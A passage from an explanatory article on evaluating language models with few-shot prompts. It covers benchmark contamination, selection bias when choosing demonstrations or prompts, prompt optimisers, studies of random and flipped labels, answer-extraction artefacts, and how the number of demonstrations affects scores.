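| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 34.6 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The outputs can't show whether Baidu included the tests deliberately or collected copies from the web.

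Some matches are false alarms. All four models produced 12.6% to 14.4% of WinoGrande, probably because a model that sees one question in a twin pair can write the other without having seen it before. The paper doesn't treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but its Anti-Hack average still counts them as wrong. Marking them wrong accounts for more than a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

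The rule also misses leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems but matched the reference solution for only 6.1%, so the rule lowers its score only from 84.76 to 78.66. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, the prompts used to detect leaks also differed from those used to measure scores. A model that reproduces a question after one prompt may not rely on memory after another.

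The Anti-Hack score is not an estimate of ability, because a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly anyway. ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it didn't write out is more informative, and can be calculated from the published percentages. On GPQA, ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly but 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's overall lead of at least 8 points probably came from the leak.

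OpenBookQA looks quite different. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is only 14.2%, but of the 73 questions it didn't reproduce, it answered 71 (97%) correctly. Either it is very good at such questions, or it had memorised those too and the test didn't detect it. The authors caution that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean.

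## Can choosing the demonstrations itself bias the score?

An evaluator can bias the score by trying several demonstration sets on the test items and keeping the one that scores best, even if every demonstration comes from a clean training split. An audit for overlap between demonstrations and test items can't detect this, because no test item is used as a demonstration.

Choosing between only two sets of demonstrations can inflate the score. With 200 test items and a true accuracy of 70% for both sets, an evaluator who tries both and reports the higher score can gain 1.8 points on average.

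### The best of twenty equal sets

Suppose 20 demonstration sets all give a model a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator runs each on 200 test items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points, so some sets will score above 70% by luck and others below. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring set would therefore score about 76% but still get only 70% of new questions right.

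In practice the errors are not independent, because all 20 sets face the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy ones, every score rises and no set gets an advantage. Luck can only separate the sets on questions that some get right and others get wrong. If d is the share of questions on which two sets typically differ in this way, and n is the number of questions, then for 20 equally good sets

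expected overstatement = 1.87 × √(d / 2n)

If two demonstration sets each score 70% and their errors are independent, they differ on 42% of the questions (d = 0.42), and the overstatement is again 6 points. If two sets typically differ on only 10% of the questions, the overstatement is 3 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) separates the shared error from the rest in the same way for systems that rewrite their own prompts.

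The number of test questions affects how much the score is overstated more than the number of demonstration sets tried. If errors are independent, trying 100 sets instead of 20 raises the overstatement from 6 points to 8, while keeping 20 sets and testing on 2,000 questions instead of 200 lowers it from 6 points to 1.9.

In practice, some demonstration sets are better than others, so searching can find a better one. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. With independent errors, the best-scoring of 20 sets would score 9.6 points higher than the average set, of which 5.8 points would be real and 3.8 would be luck. Choosing a set is worthwhile in this case, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it, especially next to a rival method that was run with a single random set.

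Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. It occurs whenever researchers compare several options on the same labelled data and report the best result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the effect doesn't depend on training a model.

### Tuned, true and multi-distribution few-shot learning

Comparing demonstration sets on validation data keeps the choice from biasing the test score, but it uses labels that the shot count doesn't include. An evaluator who compares twenty sets of five on 200 validation items can use as many as 300 labels to produce a "five-shot" prompt, 100 for the demonstrations and 200 for validation.

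Perez and colleagues distinguish three settings by the data available for such choices. For restaurant reviews, they might look like this:

| Setting | Labelled data for choosing the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned few-shot | Many more examples from the same dataset | 5 demonstrations and 200 validation reviews |
| True few-shot | Only the few examples provided | 5 reviews |
| Multi-distribution few-shot | Examples from other datasets | 5 restaurant reviews and thousands of labelled film reviews |

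They argue that tuned few-shot learning shouldn't count as few-shot. Somebody with 205 labelled reviews could train a model on them, so the fair comparison is with a method that uses all 205. Results from the multi-distribution setting aren't comparable with true few-shot results either, because the evaluator may have learned from the film reviews which prompts work.

By these definitions, GPT-3's results were tuned. According to Perez and colleagues, Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and values of k to improve GPT-3's validation accuracy. This tuning does not bias scores from a separate test split, but Brown and colleagues reported development-split results for many benchmarks whose test answers are private. If they chose k on the same split, those scores are slightly too high. With three equally good values of k and 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy, the bias would be about 1.2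 points if the errors were independent, and less if each value were tested on the same questions.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

In true few-shot learning, the evaluator has to compare prompts using the same few examples that go into them. Perez and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both of which hide some labels and measure the model's loss on them, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. Accuracy would be too coarse, since five examples allow only six possible scores and many prompts would tie.

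Cross-validation divides the examples into J groups, called folds. Each fold F takes a turn as the hidden one while the others serve as demonstrations:

CV = (1/J) · Σⱼ loss(Fⱼ after all the other folds)

Minimum description length (MDL) puts the folds in order and predicts each one from those before it:

MDL = (1/J) · Σⱼ loss(Fⱼ after F₁, …, Fⱼ₋₁)

With five examples and one in each fold, the model predicts every label in cross-validation after seeing the other four examples. Under minimum description length (MDL), it predicts the first label after no demonstrations and the fifth after four. The name comes from data compression, where the total loss measures the length of the code needed for the labels. A prompt that allows a shorter code should also help the model predict new labels. MDL needs one pass through the text, while cross-validation needs five.

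With so little data, one odd example can determine which wording cross-validation picks. Suppose the model gives each of five hidden labels a probability of 0.8 with one wording, for an average loss of 0.22. With another wording, it gives four labels 0.95 and the fifth 0.2, for an average loss of 0.36. Cross-validation picks the first wording, although the second did better on four of the five examples.

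The main experiment used LAMA, a test of factual recall in which models complete sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covered 41 relations, such as birthplace, with up to 16 wordings for each. For every wording, the researchers put five solved examples in all 120 orders and added one test item to each. They tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the full GPT-3.

On average, the wordings chosen by cross-validation and MDL scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording. They beat the average wording but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between average and best. The choice was also unreliable. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average wording only about 56% of the time, and the choice had a roughly 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. Using up to 40 examples instead of five did not consistently improve the results.

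Part of the shortfall of 5 to 7 points is probably due to luck. Perez and colleagues picked the best wording by its accuracy on the test items and then used that same accuracy in the comparison, so their "best" is the highest of up to 16 noisy scores. The comparison with the average wording doesn't have this problem, and its result is still discouraging.

They also tested ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples. They used cross-validation and MDL to choose when to stop training and what share of the words to hide for the model to guess. Across eight language tasks, the chosen settings averaged 73.0 and 73.4, slightly below the 73.9 expected from choosing at random. The settings that scored best on validation data averaged 77.2. ADAPET's published score of 77.3 was higher than those of two earlier methods, 76.8 and 74.1, but without the extra validation labels it fell behind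 both. However, the earlier methods may have benefited from validation data too.

### From wordings to demonstrations

The researchers didn't choose between demonstration sets in either experiment. In the LAMA experiment, the five examples were given, and the researchers averaged over their order. The general lesson still applies to demonstrations, because a handful of labels can't reliably separate a good option from a slightly better one. The figure of 5 to 7 points doesn't carry over, because it depends on how much scores differed between those wordings for models from 2019 and 2020.

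Choosing demonstrations is also harder with few labelled examples. Someone who has five and puts them all in the prompt can choose only their order. If they instead hold two back to compare different sets of three, the prompt is shorter and the validation set has only two examples.

### How prompt optimisers spend labels

Researchers increasingly leave these choices to prompt optimisers, programs that generate many candidate prompts and keep the ones that score best. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser that rewrites instructions. It runs the current prompt on three training examples, then has a language model revise the instruction using the outputs and feedback on them. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

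For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training examples, 300 validation examples and 300 test examples. GEPA searched for a prompt by running the system 6,871 times with Qwen3 8B. It generally uses most of its runs for validation, which only helps it choose between prompts. The final prompt may look zero-shot because it contains no demonstrations, but the search had access to 450 labelled examples.

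MIPROv2, an older optimiser, can also choose demonstrations. In the same study, it generated 18 instructions and 18 demonstration sets, using training examples that the model had solved, and searched for the combination with the best validation score. A single prompt has 324 such combinations.

Purohit and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, also select demonstration sets by validation accuracy. To avoid running the model on every set, they estimate each set's score from how similar its examples are to the validation questions. This cuts the number of model calls to about a seventh, but it still requires a labelled validation set.

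### How far validation scores overstate the gain

Hu and Tang ran GEPA with 16 or 256 validation items and checked the resulting prompts on 600 held-out items. They used TREC, in which the model sorts questions by type, Banking77, in which it sorts bank customers' queries, and GSM8K. These are some of the average gains over the starting prompt, in percentage points:

| Starting prompt | Dataset | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
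|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Simple | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Simple | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already optimised | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimised | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With a validation set of 16 items, an apparent gain of 25 points could mean almost no improvement. GEPA's held-out gains were still about the same with 16 items as with 256. Scoring each prompt on 16 items took fewer model calls, so GEPA could collect 91 candidates instead of 9 for the same total number of calls. MIPROv2 did benefit from the larger set on TREC, where it gained 11.4 held-out points instead of 5.8. In these runs MIPROv2 searched only among instructions, so the study doesn't directly test the choice of demonstrations.

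*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether choosing demonstrations biases the score. One of its methods drew 32 random sets of three demonstrations and kept the set with the best validation accuracy. In every case compared, optimised demonstrations had a smaller gap between validation and test accuracy than optimised instructions. Agrawal and colleagues later found the opposite with newer models: GEPA's instructions had a smaller gap than MIPROv2's prompts. Both the optimisers and the models had changed, so it isn't clear that either kind of prompt is generally safer to tune.

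The overstatement is often smaller than in the GEPA runs with 16 items. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimised prompts with at most 32 validation items per run. On average, the 17 revised prompts gained 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Twelve improved on validation, but three of those did worse on the test, by one item each. In a separate check, accuracy was 95.3% when Mitra and Mahmud gave the optimiser test examples as feedback and 73.4% when they withheld those examples. This leak is far worse than choosing between finished prompts by their scores, because an optimiser that can read the test questions and answers can tailor the prompt to them.

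Very small validation sets can also lead to bad choices. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development items right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out items. At that accuracy, the standard error on 24 items is almost 10 points, so the tie was little evidence that the prompts were equally good. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, against 62.4% for the untuned prompt, though the test had only 50 items. *BayesPO* (2026) reports mixed results from optimising on six examples. On one task, the new prompt scored 49%, against 81% for a prompt from an earlier optimiser, probably because the new prompt included a length rule that fitted only those six examples. On another task, the new prompt raised accuracy from 10% to 63%.

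Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, then compared ways to report the result from the same shortlist of prompts. Choosing and scoring the winner on the same items gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That reference is an average over the shortlisted prompts, so the gap includes any real advantage the winner has over the others. A better comparison is with their procedure that repeatedly chose a winner on one half of the items and scored it on the other. Reusing the items gave figures only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that procedure did, and part of this difference arises because choosing on half the items picks slightly worse prompts.

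### Separate data for drawing, choosing and scoring

A sound procedure uses three groups of labelled examples that don't overlap:

1. Draw the candidate demonstrations from the training split, after removing near-copies of validation and test items.
2. Choose the demonstrations, their order, the wording and k on the validation split.
3. Run the chosen prompt on the test split once, along with the starting prompt, and report both scores.

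Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered, the rule for choosing between them and the number of test runs. They also advise against borrowing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. The same caution applies to published demonstration sets. Hand-picking five examples for quality and label balance doesn't use the model's scores, but a set that became popular because it scored well has, in effect, been selected by score.

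The evaluator should also report all the labels that could affect the choice of demonstrations. In the example with 20 sets, that means reporting 300 labels alongside k = 5. Test labels don't count unless someone uses them to change the prompt. A rival method should get the same 300 labels, whether it uses them for fine-tuning, for a longer prompt or for its own search.

If there are too few labeled items for a large fixed test split, the evaluator can fix a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split the remaining items in two, using one part to choose a prompt and the other to score it. Xu and colleagues do this in their comparison. The average score estimates how well the selection procedure works, not how accurate any single prompt is.

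Keeping even a small set of items out of the selection helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 such items. For searches that used 16 selection items, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error in that gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred held-out items.

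## What does a model take from its demonstrations?

Demonstrations can raise a model's score even if they teach it nothing about how to do the task. The two solved restaurant reviews in the example prompt at the start convey four things:

- the format, which is a review, then "Sentiment:", then one word
- the set of possible labels, which is "positive" and "negative" (there is no "mixed")
- the kind of input, which is short, informal comments about restaurants
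- the rule linking input to answer, by which complaints are negative and praise is positive

A model trained on millions of reviews has probably already learned the rule, and may need the other parts only to identify the task. A blog post from Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in training. On this view, all four parts are evidence about which concept applies, and a model may find the right concept even if one part is missing.

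### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) removed the rule linking inputs to labels by giving the demonstrations random labels. They tested six language models, from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations from the training split, and most results are averages over five random draws of demonstrations.

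Every model was scored in two ways. The direct method picks the label most probable after the input. The channel method puts the label first and picks the one that makes the input most probable.

Replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. With two possible labels, half of the random ones are correct by chance, so the researchers also tried demonstrations that were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, these kept 92% to 100% of the gain from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the open model GPT-J did nearly 10% worse on classification but still beat its zero-shot score.

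Changing the other parts usually did more damage. The examples in this table are invented:

| Change to the demonstrations | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | "The soup was cold" → positive | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| Random labels on unrelated sentences | "The council met on Tuesday" → positive | a further 3 to 16 points lower in three of four setups |
| Random English words as labels | "The soup was cold" → lamp | 5 to 16 points below random labels with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
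| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | "The soup was cold" | close to having no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. But three of the six models did no better than guessing on many datasets when they used the direct method with correct labels, so random labels could not have lowered their scores much on those datasets.

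### What the averages hid

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment on 17 classification datasets, using the direct method and plain accuracy. They corrupted an increasing share of the labels and fitted a straight line to the scores. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels corrupted, or about 31 points if every label is wrong and 15 if labels are random in a two-label task.

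The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset. Where it was below 0.1, the models struggled to do the task at all.

Label frequencies may explain some of the hate speech result. Suppose 90% of posts are harmless. Flipping every label makes 90% of the demonstrations "hateful", and a model that always repeats the most common label falls from 90% accuracy to 10%. Yoo and colleagues checked this by using equal numbers of each label on the imbalanced datasets. The average slopes were still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for the other.

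Correct labels matter little on some tasks and a great deal on others, so after this reply it was no longer reasonable to say that they hardly matter in general. The channel method is less sensitive to them. Min and colleagues had already seen some of this variation, including a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

### Flipped labels

Random labels contain no rule, so they can't show whether a model would follow a new rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the demonstrations but scored answers against the correct labels. A model that scores 90% with correct demonstrations would score 10% if it followed the flipped ones perfectly.

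Small models barely changed their answers when the demonstrations' labels were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a much larger model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Large models lost little accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar". They could only use these labels correctly by learning the rule from the prompt. Min and colleagues' conclusion therefore seemed to hold mainly for smaller models. These results are averages over a few datasets with 100 test questions each, which is enough to detect such large effects.

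Training matters as well as size. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning from demonstrations labeled "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning made the model better at learning rules from demonstrations, but even more inclined to rely on the usual meaning of a label such as "positive".

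*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that developers can undo this by training models on demonstrations with arbitrary symbols as labels. The models became much better at following flipped labels, even though the training had included no flipped labels.

### Learning a rule that is not in the training data

Accuracy may not reflect the full effect of wrong labels in the demonstrations. If wrong labels reduce a model's probability for the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gives that answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured these probabilities for Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine tasks.

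Random labels in the demonstrations made predictions significantly worse in almost every case where the model could do the task with correct labels. For Llama 2 70B on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average log-probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, as much as if each probability had been multiplied by 0.6.

The strongest evidence that models can learn a rule came from a new task built from private messages that two of the researchers had sent each other. Models had to identify which researcher wrote each message. The messages had never been public, so the models could not have learned the two writing styles in training. With labelled messages as demonstrations, all but one of the models did better than guessing.

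Kossen and colleagues also disagreed with Wei and colleagues about flipped labels. They found that smaller models did respond to flipped labels, and that large models never fully adopted the rule those labels implied. Predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, even when demonstrations filled the context window. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models gave the flipped label for 51.6% of film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, which is about what guessing would produce.

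Models learn rules from demonstrations, but a rule in the prompt competes with what the model learned in training. When the two agree, as they do in most benchmarks, the demonstrations may add little, and readers can't tell from the score which one the model used.

### Correct demonstrations that mislead

The kind of input in a demonstration can matter even when every label is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film review sentences, for example changing "I can say … that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", and changed the label to negative. They put 32 demonstrations in each prompt, replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited ones, and tested the models on ordinary sentences.

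Accuracy fell consistently across models, from Llama 2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and sometimes dropped below the zero-shot score. Every prompt stated the task and the two allowed answers, so unclear instructions probably don't explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that with so many negations in the prompt, a model may start to reverse its answers for ordinary sentences too.

They found similar losses on mathematics problems when they added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations but left the solutions unchanged. The losses were generally larger for small models and hard tasks. A correct demonstration can therefore lower the score, and checking the labels would not reveal this.

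### When the gain comes from answer extraction

A demonstration can also raise the score by showing the model how to end its answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a clear example in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Two widely used evaluation frameworks, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in the output as the model's answer. But zero-shot prompts often included an instruction to box the answer with a LaTeX command, and the boxed answer might not be the last number.

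Demonstrations can raise a model's score by showing it how to present its answer, even if its arithmetic was already right. One GSM8K problem asks how many trees workers planted if a grove went from 15 trees to 21. Suppose a model puts the correct answer, 6, in a box and then adds "so there are now 21 trees". If the scoring program takes the last number in the response, it reads 21 and marks the answer wrong. When the demonstrations end with "So the answer is 6", the model tends to end the same way, and the program finds the right number.

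Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the boxed number. In their first comparison, they corrected only the zero-shot results, and the corrected zero-shot score beat every few-shot score. This shows that the old zero-shot score was too low, but it doesn't show that demonstrations are useless.

The masked demonstrations in the same experiment are more informative. The researchers replaced the questions with "xxx", then the reasoning too, and finally the closing phrase, "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step, and with everything masked it was back at the uncorrected zero-shot level. Keeping only the closing phrase still helped, as you'd expect if much of the benefit came from making the answer easier to extract.

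The choice of scoring program can distort comparisons between models in the same way. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) used two programs to score the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B on 500 competition problems. The base version led by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 with the other.

The same study found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B scored about 58% on GSM8K without demonstrations and 91.5% with eight. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that such models rely on particular prompting patterns. But Cheng and colleagues' findings on the same benchmark are a reason to check how many of the zero-shot answers were correct but hard to extract.

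### Do demonstrations improve the reasoning itself?

Cheng and colleagues then applied their correction to every prompt. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 5,000 in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. All prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the few-shot ones added eight worked solutions from the training split. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing them, including random selection and similarity search.

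For most strong models, few-shot scores were about the same as the zero-shot score or lower. The occasional gains on GSM8K were around 0.2 points, or three problems. Demonstrations with better solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, improved on the usual ones and in a few cases scored higher than zero-shot, such as when Qwen2.5 72B was given six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH.

The researchers also damaged the demonstrations by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. This usually made little difference to the corrected scores, especially for Qwen2.5 72B. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations.

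Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. With the demonstrations, the model got 92 problems right that it had missed before and missed 91 that it had got right, so the result changed on 14% of the test. Something in the longer prompt affected the answers, even if it didn't make them better on average.

Weak and older models, by contrast, did benefit from demonstrations. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B all improved significantly, even with corrected answer extraction. Cheng and colleagues believe that the worked solutions supplied reasoning steps these models couldn't produce alone. Some of the gain could still come from formatting, if weak models often fail to box their answers without an example.

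They suggest that newer models gain less from demonstrations because their training already included a lot of step-by-step reasoning. It may also have included GSM8K's training split, in which case the demonstrations would contain little new.

The evidence is limited to two mathematics datasets. Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt once, arguing that repeated runs were unnecessary because greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, gives the same output every time. But repeating the experiment with other demonstrations or slightly different wording would have shown how stable the scores were. The results on 183 problems changed between two prompts, which makes the standard error of the difference about 1 point, so a real gain or loss of up to 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

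### Reasoning models

Demonstrations may harm the performance of reasoning models, which are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and they recommend zero-shot prompts. They give no figures with this advice, and their own results include a score on DROP with three demonstrations.

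According to *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024), OpenAI advised that demonstrations might not help o1, its first reasoning model, because it already reasons step by step. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) similarly argues that training had begun to give models what elaborate prompts used to provide.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better demonstrations would solve the problem. For each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA's Diamond subset, they found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 and used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on those problems as demonstrations. They tested five models from the Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. The distilled models were trained on R1's reasoning, so the demonstrations matched the style of their training data.

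A single demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and 1% to 5% on GPQA. With three demonstrations, the losses reached 35% on AIME and 8% on GPQA. The exact losses are uncertain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell for all five models on both tests.

Some models copied a demonstration's steps even when they didn't fit the question. In one case, the demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups, each summing to about 18. The question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model reused the two sums of 18 and missed what divisibility required. Choosing demonstrations by similarity search makes this mistake more likely, because it finds problems that look alike but may need different methods.

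Wang and colleagues recovered some of the loss by removing the demonstrations before the model wrote its final answer. A longer procedure worked better. The model first compares the demonstration problem with the new one and notes which methods might carry over, then solves the new problem from those notes without seeing the demonstration's solution. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME with this procedure. The demonstrations contained useful information, but the model had to extract it in a separate step.

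### What demonstrations can still teach strong models

The warning about DeepSeek-R1 does not hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025), the model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Its accuracy rose from 76.8% without demonstrations to 91.3% with 30 from the training split, but fell to 82.6% with 50. GPT-4o also improved, from 71.3% without demonstrations to 86.6% with 40.

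The model could interpret reviews without demonstrations, but it had no information about where these annotators drew the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", because the instruction didn't specify it. Huang and Wang used only one random set for each number of demonstrations, so the 30 may have been unusually helpful by chance. But the model scored higher with demonstrations than without them at all six counts tested, and the gain of more than 14 points is far too large to be sampling error in a test set of about 550 reviews.

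Specialised knowledge may be another such case. Munjal and colleagues compared base models with and without demonstrations on GSM8K and on MedCalc, which asks for clinical calculations such as risk scores and dosages. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right:

| Base model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, few-shot | MedCalc, zero-shot | MedCalc, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
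| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 83.3 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 93.3 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 95.4 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 63.0 | 79.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 97.9 | 76.2 | 89.4 |

On GSM8K, the strongest models had almost no room to improve. On MedCalc, all five models with at least 8 billion parameters gained between 9 and 20 points. A plausible explanation is that a worked example can contain a clinical formula or convention that the model doesn't reliably remember, while grade-school arithmetic doesn't require such knowledge. But the experiment didn't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the format, and two of the small models lost more than 15 points.

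## Do more demonstrations raise the score?

More demonstrations often raise the score, but the gains tend to shrink and can turn into losses. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports that using more demonstrations was usually but not always better. On LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The paper suggests that models need several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. The prompt with no demonstrations used a different format, which may explain part of the drop from none to one.

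The content of the demonstrations can matter more than their number. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems. Some prompts asked for or demonstrated a chain of thought, while others used answers alone. These are the accuracies in percent:

| k | MultiArith, answers only | MultiArith, chain of thought | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, chain of thought |
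|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 84.8 | 15.6 | 41.3 |
| 4 | – | 89.2 and 90.5 | – | – |
| 8 | 33.8 | 93.0 | 15.6 | 48.7 |

Going from two demonstrations to eight made almost no difference when they contained only answers. When they also included reasoning, the same increase added 8.2 points on MultiArith and 7.4 on GSM8K. There are two scores for k = 4 because Kojima and colleagues split the eight demonstrations into halves to see how much the score changed with different examples. They ran each experiment once.

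### Why the gains level off or reverse

A model can learn the format from the first one or two demonstrations, after which more demonstrations don't help with format. Several recent results fit this pattern. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether language models can replace human annotators, tried up to 15 demonstrations and found little change beyond three to five in most cases. *ThinkLog* (2026), a system that writes logging code, gained little from five demonstrations instead of one. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of two Gemini 2.0 models on algebra tasks levelled off at about ten demonstrations and usually fell beyond 50.

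A small demonstration set can also misrepresent the label distribution. If a task has four equally common labels, five random demonstrations leave out at least one label 77% of the time, and eight do so 38% of the time. A balanced set of four, with one demonstration per label, becomes unbalanced when the evaluator adds a fifth.

Long prompts may lower scores by diluting attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier tokens when processing a new one. Standard attention weights sum to 1, so each added demonstration competes for weight with the question and the earlier demonstrations.

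In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call the resulting decline "over-prompting". They had seven instruction-tuned models sort software requirements into functional ones (what the software does) and non-functional ones (such as security), with up to 160 demonstrations. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations, then slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did poorly with more than 20, either labelling every requirement functional or guessing.

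Dilution may explain these declines, but so may the lower relevance of the added examples. For the curves, Tang and colleagues picked the demonstrations that shared the most distinctive words with each question, so every increase in k added less relevant ones. Scores might have fallen less if all 160 examples had been as relevant as the first ten.

### Hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

Later models had much longer context windows than GPT-3, so their prompts could hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Researchers call this many-shot in-context learning. According to *AdapShot* (2026), an early study by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) using Google's Gemini 1.5 found substantial gains from hundreds of demonstrations. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) adds that the largest number did not always give the best result.

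*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) measured where the gains level off. It tested open models on five classification datasets, using 250 test items from each. The table shows the results for a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token window. TREC-fine is TREC with more detailed question types, while NLU and Clinic-150 contain requests to digital assistants. The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth.

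| Dataset | Labels | Tokens per demonstration | Demonstrations needed for 95% of the best accuracy | Tokens needed | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 22.7 | 75 | 1,700 | 90.0 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 23.7 | 500 | 11,900 | 77.2 |
| NLU | 68 | 20.7 | 500 | 10,400 | 87.5 |
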